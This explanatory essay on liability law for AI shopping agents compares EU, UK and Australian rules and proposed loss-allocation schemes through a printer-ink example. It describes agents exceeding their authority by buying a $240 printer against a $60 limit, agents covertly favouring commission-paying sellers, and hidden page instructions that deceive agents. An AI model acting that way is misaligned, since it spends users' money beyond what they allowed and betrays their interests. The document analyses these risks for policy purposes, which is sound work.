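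It is unclear whether unfair-practices law applies when only the agent read the lie. The law protects consumers, and *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection* (Busch, 2026) points out that EU law offers no equivalent protection to the agents acting for them. A false listing on an ordinary product page is easy to deal with because it would mislead a person as well. But text that people can't see, such as an instruction planted in a page's code, deceives only software. A court could still find a breach because the consumer bought something they would not otherwise have bought, which would fit a law concerned mainly with effects.

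The provider did not make the false statement, and reasonable care does not require it to guarantee that every product is genuine. If the listing would have fooled a careful human shopper, the user will probably lose a claim based on carelessness. The user has a better case if the provider ignored evidence it could easily have checked, such as the manufacturer's list of authorised sellers. The case is stronger if other users had already reported the seller and the agent kept buying from it. Probably only the provider knows how many complaints it received.

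### The undisclosed commission

In version D, the agent paid $58 for ink sold elsewhere for $35 because the provider earned a commission. The seller did nothing wrong, so the user's complaint is against the provider. The provider is also a business dealing with a consumer and has to follow unfair-practices law.

The CMA guidance includes a similar case, a deal-comparison service whose agent asks customers what they want and finds the cheapest matching offers. The results should be accurate, and the business should disclose how much of the market the agent searched, how it ranks results and any links with suppliers. If the provider in version D promised the cheapest ink, it made a false claim. If it promised only "ink under $60", the user has to argue that hiding the commission was a misleading omission.

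EU law specifically bans search results that conceal paid placement. That ban is hard to apply to an agent that buys without showing any results, because its provider might argue that it never displayed a ranking. The general rule on misleading omissions is a safer basis for a claim. The test would be whether the average consumer might have decided differently if told about the commission, for example by checking another shop.

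Under English law, someone who buys on another person's behalf and secretly takes a commission from the seller must hand it over to that person. The UK Supreme Court applied this rule in 2014 to a consultant who had negotiated the purchase of a Monte Carlo hotel for a group of investors and taken a €10 million commission from the seller. The company that provides an AI agent might also owe the consumer this kind of loyalty, although the agent itself can't.

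The same court took a narrower view in 2025. It held that car dealers who arranged loans for their customers, and took commissions from the lenders, did not owe those customers a duty of loyalty, because the dealers were plainly pursuing their own interest in selling cars. An agent's provider would compare itself to the dealers. The user could answer that the provider was not selling the product itself and had invited the user to let it choose. That answer would be stronger if the provider had advertised the agent as working only for the user. Even if the user won, they might recover only the commission, which at 4% is $2.32, compared with the $23 they overpaid.

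### What the Digital Fairness Act would change

The European Commission proposed a more direct rule on 11 November 2026. Its Digital Fairness Act would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive and add duties for businesses that offer consumers software that can conclude contracts. Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026) explains that the duties in Article 26 would cover both a retailer's own shopping assistant and an independent agent that buys from many shops. Financial services would be exempt.

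On first use, the consumer would have to choose whether to confirm every contract, only those that meet certain criteria, such as being above a set price, or none. They could change this choice at any time. Dolejš, in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*, cites a law firm's reading that the definition may even include simple tools that follow fixed rules.

A separate rule addresses version D. If the provider receives any payment for proposing a contract, or has a conflict of interest involving the merchant, the agent must disclose this and obtain the consumer's confirmation, even if the consumer has chosen not to confirm anything. Legal 500 points out that an agent funded by subscriptions could therefore buy without asking, while one funded by commissions would have to ask each time. That would give providers a commercial reason to avoid commissions, which may protect users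 more than the disclosure does.

The disclosure may have less effect, since labels did not significantly change people's choices in Salvi and colleagues' e-book experiment. Models often failed to mention sponsorship in Wu and colleagues' flight tests, so ordinary software would have to add the notice. The agent would also have to state basic facts, such as the price and the merchant's identity, before asking for consent. A user who reads all this would learn that the ink costs $58 and that the provider earns a commission, but might not learn that another shop charges $35.

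Article 26 would help the consumer less in the other versions. A user who chose to confirm purchases above $60 would have a good complaint if the agent bought the printer without asking. In version A, the agent could still pick the wrong cartridge even if the provider offered all the required settings.

A breach of the new duties would automatically count as an unfair practice (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, *The Digital Fairness Act*, 2026). In large cross-border cases, the Commission could fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. Busch's July paper had found that existing rules barely address who bears the risk of a wrong purchase. Busch welcomed the proposal for filling a gap left by the EU's other digital laws (Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues, *Digitalregeln*, 2026). *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues,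 2026) left open whether the proposal would adequately protect people who use AI agents.

None of this is law yet, because the European Parliament and the EU's member states still have to agree on a text. The rules would apply 12 months after that text enters into force. The Science Media Center Germany, which published Busch's comments, cites a timeline that would make the act fully binding by 2030 at the latest. Until then, a European user in version D has to find out that the commission exists and then argue from the general rules on misleading omissions.

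## Proposals for who should bear the loss

The European Commission wants special rules for software that buys on a consumer's behalf. A year earlier, Australia's government had concluded that its general consumer law could already handle AI, though it has since become less certain about agents. Special rules don't settle who should pay when an agent follows all of them and still buys the wrong product.

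### Australia's case for existing law

In October 2025, the Australian Treasury's *Review of AI and the Australian Consumer Law* concluded that existing protections were generally well adapted to AI. The Australian Consumer Law applies to every industry and relies on broad principles, such as that businesses must not mislead customers and that services must be fit for their purpose. The Treasury argued that detailed rules might be clearer for a while but would leave gaps as technology changed.

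Under this law, a business that misleads a customer is liable even if it acted honestly and reasonably. Some respondents to the Treasury's consultation worried about small businesses, which may buy a ready-made chatbot without knowing how often it invents answers. The Treasury defended the rule with the example of a small business that pays $1,000 a month for a chatbot. If the chatbot misleads customers, the business is liable to them, but it may be able to recover its loss from the chatbot's supplier because the service was not fit for purpose. Similarly, when goods are faulty, the shop gives the customer a remedy, so the customer can ignore the supply chain. The manufacturer must then reimburse the shop if the manufacturer caused the fault.

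The fitness rule could also help consumers harmed by their own agents. If a provider promises that its agent will stay within a spending limit and the agent exceeds it, an Australian user could argue that the service was unfit for its purpose and claim compensation without proving carelessness, which a British user would probably have to prove.

The Australian Treasury acknowledged that someone who buys an unsuitable product on an AI assistant's recommendation may struggle to win damages without technical information about the assistant. It nevertheless considered the burden of proof appropriate, and saw too little evidence to justify a presumption like the one in the AI Liability Directive, which the EU has since withdrawn. There is some reason to doubt that conclusion, because only 23% of consumers in a 2023 survey cited by the Treasury were able to resolve their problem directly with the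 business.

The law can treat what a company's directors, employees and human agents know or intend as what the company itself knows or intends. The Treasury's main reservation about AI agents was that this may not work when an AI system makes the decision. It had received no evidence of a problem but accepted that agentic AI might require another look. Its consultation closed in November 2024, ten months before OpenAI introduced Instant Checkout, so few respondents can have had experience of agents that buy.

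On the day of the review, the government promised to keep the law under review as agentic AI developed (Australian Treasury, 2025). Its position has since shifted. Its national AI plan, as summarised in the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe*, mentioned only "minor opportunities to clarify existing rules".

By June 2026, Andrew Leigh, Australia's assistant minister responsible for competition, was more worried. In his speech *Competition policy for invisible agents* (Australian Treasury, 2026), he still wanted to use existing laws where they fit, but warned about hidden steering. For example, an agent asked to find running shoes under $100 might favour products that support a particular checkout system, so the consumer doesn't see a better shoe from a small shop. Leigh proposed four tests for a market with agents: agents that claim to act for users should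 be loyal to them, rival businesses should have fair access, regulators should be able to check how agents behave, and "firms should answer for the agents they deploy".

On 20 July, six ministers announced the Australian Government's *AI Consumer safety priorities*. Leigh is to examine consumer law options for dealing with agents that make purchases, according to GovTech Review's *Government's AI safety priorities announced*. The law firm Gadens has told businesses that use such agents to prepare for possible new obligations. In November, the Singapore newspaper Tamil Murasu (2026) reported that Australia was also working on its competition laws in response to AI.

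A separate bill, introduced in April, would ban conduct that unreasonably manipulates consumers. The planned start date is 1 July 2027, according to the Consumers' Federation of Australia's *Consultation on Draft Unfair Trading Practices Legislation*. Consumer advocates want more safeguards. CHOICE's *Sign the petition for safe, fair and accountable AI* argues that without safeguards, AI could shift power even further towards big corporations.

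If firms must answer for the agents they deploy, the provider is the obvious candidate to pay for an honest mistake, but Leigh did not specify whether it should pay for every wrong order or only for those it could have prevented.

### A law written for human shoppers

Law professors Mark Bartholomew and Samuel Becher argue for new rules in *Consumer Protection Law Was Not Built for Robot Shoppers*, a July 2026 essay in The Regulatory Review. Advertising law protects people from deceptive claims, disclosure rules give them information, and trademarks help them recognise who made a product. All three depend on a person deliberating at some point in the transaction, which Bartholomew and Becher think may no longer happen when an agent does the shopping.

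Leigh answers that a misleading statement is still misleading when a model produces it. That covers agents that make statements for businesses, but Bartholomew and Becher write about agents that read for consumers. They have a point about these agents, because an instruction hidden in a product page deceives only software, and the British rules on ordering online assume that a human presses the button.

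They also describe losses that no refund would cover. An agent trained on past purchases may keep buying to suit tastes its user no longer has, and choosing a gift or joining a boycott means less if software does it. They therefore want every shopping agent to have an off button for such choices. They would also let users move their preferences and histories to a competing agent, and require standardised labels showing which sources an agent consults and whether it favours affiliated sellers. Because the technology changes quickly, they want any new law to expire after a set period unless legislators renew it.

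These proposals would make it easier to compare agents and to stop using one, but they would not compensate a shopper who lost $240. The labels are also one more disclosure that shoppers may ignore. Bartholomew and Becher want independent auditors to verify the labels. The audits may matter more than the labels themselves, because they can expose a biased agent even if no shopper reads its label.

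### Five rules applied to the ink order

A legislature that wanted to divide losses more deliberately could choose among several rules. The table applies five of them to the printer-ink example, assuming the user cannot get a refund from the seller.

| Rule | A: wrong cartridge | B: $240 printer | C: counterfeit ink | D: $58 ink sold elsewhere at $35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user bears the loss | User | User | User | User |
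| The provider pays for every mistake (strict liability) | Provider | Provider | Provider, if the rule covers sellers' fraud | Provider only if overpaying counts as a mistake |
| The provider pays if careless (fault) | User, unless the provider left out a worthwhile check | Provider | User, unless the provider ignored warnings | Unclear, because the provider acted deliberately |
| The provider must be loyal to the user | User | User | User | Provider |
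| Insurance or a fund pays | Fund | Fund | Fund | Probably the user |

### The user bears the loss

The argument for leaving losses with users is that they chose to delegate and benefit from the time saved and the bargains found, so they should also accept the mistakes. The shop and the bank had no part in that choice and usually cannot see the user's instructions to the agent. The rule is also easy to apply, since nobody has to work out why an order went wrong. Banks that treat an agent's payments as the customer's own already use similar reasoning, as does Target in the terms for its shopping assistant.

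Users also know things that nobody else does. Only the Anthropic employee whose agent bought a duplicate snowboard could easily have told the agent that they already had one at home. If someone else pays for such mistakes, users have less reason to mention what they own.

The objection to making users bear the loss is that they can choose whether to delegate but have little control over how well the agent works. They cannot retrain the model or add a second one to check its orders. They can inspect every purchase themselves, but then the agent saves them hardly any time. Whether users should bear the loss therefore depends on how easily they can prevent mistakes compared with the provider.

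### The cheapest way to avoid a mistake

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that a loss should fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. Suppose 2% of an agent's orders go wrong and each wrong purchase loses $20, so the average loss is 40 cents an order. The provider can add a check that costs 10 cents an order and lowers the error rate to 0.5%, which cuts the average loss by 30 cents, to 10 cents. A user who checks each order spends 50 cents' worth of time to save at most 40 cents.

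If users bear the loss, they sensibly don't check, and the provider has no direct reason to check either. Mistakes then cost 40 cents an order. If the provider bears the loss, it adds the check and pays 20 cents an order, 10 for the check and 10 for the remaining mistakes. Moving the loss to the provider therefore saves 20 cents an order, or $200,000 a month for an agent that places a million orders monthly.

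The provider would probably pass its 20 cents on to users, who would still be better off because they would no longer lose an average of 40 cents an order. If the provider earns commissions, it might not need to raise prices, since a 4% commission on a $55 cartridge is $2.20.

A provider could also add the check voluntarily and advertise it, but users would need to be able to compare error rates, and they rarely can. The participants in Project Deal did not notice when a weaker agent cost them money.

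### When the answer changes

The next table gives the average cost of an order, including the cost of checks and remaining mistakes, when one number changes and the others stay the same. Except in the last row, users who check catch every mistake.

| | Nobody checks | Only the provider checks | Only the user checks | Both check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | $0.40 | $0.20 | $0.50 | $0.60 |
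| The provider's check costs $0.35 | $0.40 | $0.45 | $0.50 | $0.85 |
| The user's check costs $0.05 | $0.40 | $0.20 | $0.05 | $0.15 |
| A wrong purchase loses $240 | $4.80 | $1.30 | $0.50 | $0.60 |
| A wrong purchase loses $240 and users catch 60% of mistakes | $4.80 | $1.30 | $2.42 | $1.08 |

If the provider's check costs 35 cents and prevents 30 cents of losses, nobody should check, and the law only determines who bears the 40 cents. If a glance by the user costing 5 cents is enough, as it would have been for the snowboard, the user should bear the loss.

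Expensive purchases are also worth the user's attention. In Yan's experiment, people who had to approve every action blocked only about 60% of the unrequested ones. At that rate, the cheapest arrangement for a purchase that could result in a $240 loss is for both the provider and the user to check it. If users caught every unrequested action, they alone should check.

When the provider and the user can each prevent losses by checking, making one side pay for everything removes the other side's reason to check. Even a split that sounds fair, such as half each, may give one side too little reason to check. Suppose that, once the provider has added its check, the user's check costs 50 cents and prevents 72 cents of losses. A user who bears half of each loss would save only 36 cents by checking and so wouldn't bother. A user who bears 75% would save 54 cents and would check. The provider would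 bear the other 25% and still save 36 cents from its 10-cent check. These numbers are invented, and the percentages that work depend on them.

Another proposal is to make the provider pay for the loss unless the user ignored a clear question. That would give users a strong reason to answer carefully. It would also give providers a reason to ask about everything, because each approval would move the risk to the user, even if the user had not read the screen.

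The loss is also easy to overstate. If the shop can resell the returned printer for $200, the loss is only $40 plus postage. At $40, the check is no longer worth 50 cents of the user's time, so the provider should again bear the loss. Easy returns therefore make it less important for users to supervise their agents.

### Strict liability and careless users

Under strict liability, the provider pays for a wrong purchase even if it took every reasonable precaution. Users who cannot prove that a missing check caused their loss can therefore still be compensated. Strict liability also encourages the provider to look for improvements that no court would have thought to demand, such as the system Yang and colleagues built to track a customer's changing requirements.

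The rule can leave careful users no better off. Suppose one user in ten writes careless requests and gets 11% of orders wrong, while the others get 1% wrong, so the average is still 2%. If the provider's check removes three quarters of everyone's mistakes and the provider charges everyone 20 cents an order, careful users pay exactly what they used to lose. All the benefit goes to the careless users, who used to lose $2.20 an order.

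Strict liability could also make more users careless. If three in ten wrote sloppy requests, the charge would have to rise to 30 cents, and careful users would be 10 cents worse off than when they bore their own losses. A provider could limit this by having users pay the first few dollars of each loss or by charging more to users who claim often.

Another problem is that a shopper who regrets a purchase might falsely claim that the agent misunderstood. If this happened in one order out of a hundred, it would add another 20 cents an order to the provider's costs, doubling them under the original numbers.

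The best objection to strict liability is that it needs a definition of a mistake. A cartridge that doesn't fit the printer is an easy case. But if a user asks for a birthday present for a ten-year-old and the child dislikes it, the agent may have done nothing wrong. If the provider had to pay whenever a user was disappointed, it might stop offering to choose presents. A workable rule would probably have to cover only mistakes that someone can check against a record, such as a broken spending limit, a duplicate order or an incompatible part.

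*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) treats strict liability for companies that deploy agents as an open question. It warns that strict liability will discourage companies from using agents if they have no practical way to manage or insure the risk. This is more likely when an agent can empty a savings account than when it can make a $20 mistake, and more likely for a new provider than for one with billions in reserve. Leigh similarly warned that rules only large firms can afford to follow may protect those firms from competition.

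### Liability for fault

A fault rule makes the provider pay only if it was careless. Under the original numbers, a court would probably consider it careless to omit a 10-cent check that saves 30 cents. The provider would add the check, just as it would under strict liability, and an order would cost 20 cents in total under either rule. But under the fault rule, users would bear the cost of mistakes that get past the check.

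A negligence rule has some appeal because a provider that has taken every worthwhile precaution owes nothing more, and users still have a reason to write clear requests. But it leads to the same precautions as strict liability only if courts can learn which precautions were available and what they cost, and the provider holds most of that information.

Courts would also have to decide what counts as carelessness by software. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), the law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin propose judging AI by objective standards, because it has no intentions for a court to examine. A court would ask whether the system behaved as a reasonable person would have in its position, and the people and companies responsible for it would be liable if it had not. Ayres and Balkin argue that a company should not be able to lower the standard of care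 it owes by replacing a human with an AI system.

This works well in version B, because no careful assistant with $60 to spend on ink would have bought a $240 printer. It doesn't matter whether the model had any intent. In version A, a careful person might also have misread the model number, so the user might lose.

Comparing agents with people is harder when agents make fewer mistakes but stranger ones. Suppose human assistants get 3% of orders wrong, always in understandable ways, while an agent gets 2% wrong, and half of its mistakes are ones no person would make. If the provider is liable for each mistake a person wouldn't have made, it pays for half of the agent's mistakes, even though the agent is more reliable overall. It would pay for none under a rule that compared total error rates. The first rule seems better for consumers, because they can prepare for the mistakes people usually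 make but are unlikely to think of telling an agent not to buy a printer when they ask for ink. But it may also discourage providers from releasing an agent that would reduce mistakes overall.

Under a fault rule, a provider can be liable even if nobody could have predicted what its agent would do. Blycha and colleagues argue that the law requires a company to foresee the kind of harm, not the exact way it happens. Agents are known to exceed their instructions, so a careful company has to plan for the risk that they will act unpredictably.

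### A duty of loyalty

The cheapest-avoider calculation is of little use in version D. The user overpaid by $23, but most of that was a transfer to the seller and the provider, not an economic loss. No check would have prevented the overpayment, because the agent did what the provider wanted.

A duty of loyalty would require the provider to put the user's interests ahead of its own when its agent chooses a product, much as a financial adviser or solicitor must with a client. Leigh compares a provider that fails to do this to a travel agent who secretly takes payments to send families to worse hotels. Leigh's version of the duty would require providers to disclose payments, commissions and affiliations in a form that both people and machines can read.

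A duty of loyalty does little about honest mistakes, since a perfectly loyal agent can still order the wrong product. It is also unclear how much the duty requires. An agent that must always find the lowest price might have to search hundreds of shops to save a few cents. In the Australian Treasury's view, existing law does not require a shop's chatbot that recommends the shop's own appliances to mention that a rival sells one for less, unless the shop has let customers expect a comparison of the whole market. That seems right for a shop's assistant, but a buying agent is different because users have good reason to expect it to work for them.

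Enforcement is the main weakness. In version D, the provider might have to hand over its commission of $2.32. If only one affected user in a hundred finds out and claims, the provider keeps the other 99 commissions, worth about $230. Each successful claim would have to cost the provider at least $232 to make the practice unprofitable.

Regulators could instead raise the chance of detection by making the 10,000 similar purchases that no single user will make. Leigh suggests that they run controlled tests with invented consumers who ask for the same product at the same time but differ in income, urgency or loyalty. The tests would show whether prices or rankings changed with the buyer, and whether products affiliated with the provider were placed higher.

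### Insurance and shared funds

Providers could also pool losses by paying a small amount per order into a fund or to an insurer, which would compensate users without determining who was at fault. Under the original numbers, with the provider's check in place, 10 cents an order would cover all the losses. Handling claims at $5 each would add 2.5 cents an order. A user who would never sue over $20 might well fill in a short claim form.

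Pooling losses can remove the reason to prevent mistakes. Suppose two providers place equal numbers of orders, one with an error rate of 0.5% and the other with 4%, and each mistake costs $20. Their average losses are 10 cents and 80 cents per order. If both pay 45 cents per order into the pool, the careful provider subsidises the other and gains nothing from being careful. An insurer can charge each provider according to its record, but it needs reliable data on mistakes, which only the providers have.

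Many mistakes may also happen at once. Car insurance works partly because most drivers don't crash on the same day, but an update to one model can affect every user of an agent. An agent with 500,000 orders a week would normally produce $50,000 in claims. If a faulty update raised its error rate to 5% for one week, the claims would reach $500,000, or ten weeks' premiums. The fund would need large reserves or an insurer of its own.

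Pooling is most attractive for losses that neither the user nor the provider could easily have prevented, such as a convincing counterfeit from a seller who has disappeared. It suits version D badly, because a fund that repaid users for overpriced ink would spread the cost of one provider's commissions over all the others.

### Duties for each party

In *Delegation Rights*, Zhang and Xu (2026) propose dividing responsibility among the parties. When something went wrong, responsibility would fall on the party best placed to prevent, monitor or control the risk. The paper is mainly about who decides whether an agent may operate inside its user's account on a platform, such as an online marketplace. Under the certification system it proposes, a platform could not refuse a certified agent merely because it was automated, but could still block uncertified agents.

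| Party | What it would mainly answer for |
|---|---|
| Agent provider | Actions outside the user's authorisation, unsafe automation, privacy breaches, missing records, misleading claims about compliance |
| Platform | Unfair exclusion of certified agents, refusals without recorded reasons, careless security |
| User | Knowingly authorising a malicious agent, fraudulent instructions, knowingly overriding required warnings |
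| Certifier | Grossly negligent or corrupt reviews, failure to update standards after known risks |

Under the list, a user who approves an order without reading it carefully is not responsible unless they knowingly overrode a required warning. Zhang and Xu would support these duties with insurance, escrow and quick dispute procedures, and might require providers of high-risk agents to post a bond before certification.

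In version B, the provider would clearly be responsible because the agent exceeded its authority. The list fits the other versions less well. In version A, the agent stayed within its authority but chose badly. The list assigns no duty to the dishonest seller in version C and does not expressly cover the commission in version D. Zhang and Xu acknowledge that their economic model does not produce a single correct liability rule, so the list rests on their judgement about who can control what.

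In *Governing AI Agents* (2025), the legal scholar Noam Kolt argues that tying liability to control rewards providers that control less. Suppose one provider monitors every order and can stop a suspicious one, while another installs its agent on the user's computer, keeps no records and leaves all the settings to the user. The second provider could argue that it should pay less because it has less control, even though its users are worse protected.

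One way to avoid this problem is to assign the loss to whoever could have had control at a reasonable cost. A provider that never built the 10-cent check could still have prevented the mistake more cheaply than its users. Zhang and Xu partly do this by holding providers responsible for missing records. This approach is harder to apply to a developer that publishes a model for anyone to download. The developer cannot check the orders that strangers' agents later place, and making it pay for them might end free releases of such models. But exempting it would give other companies a reason to release their models in the same way.
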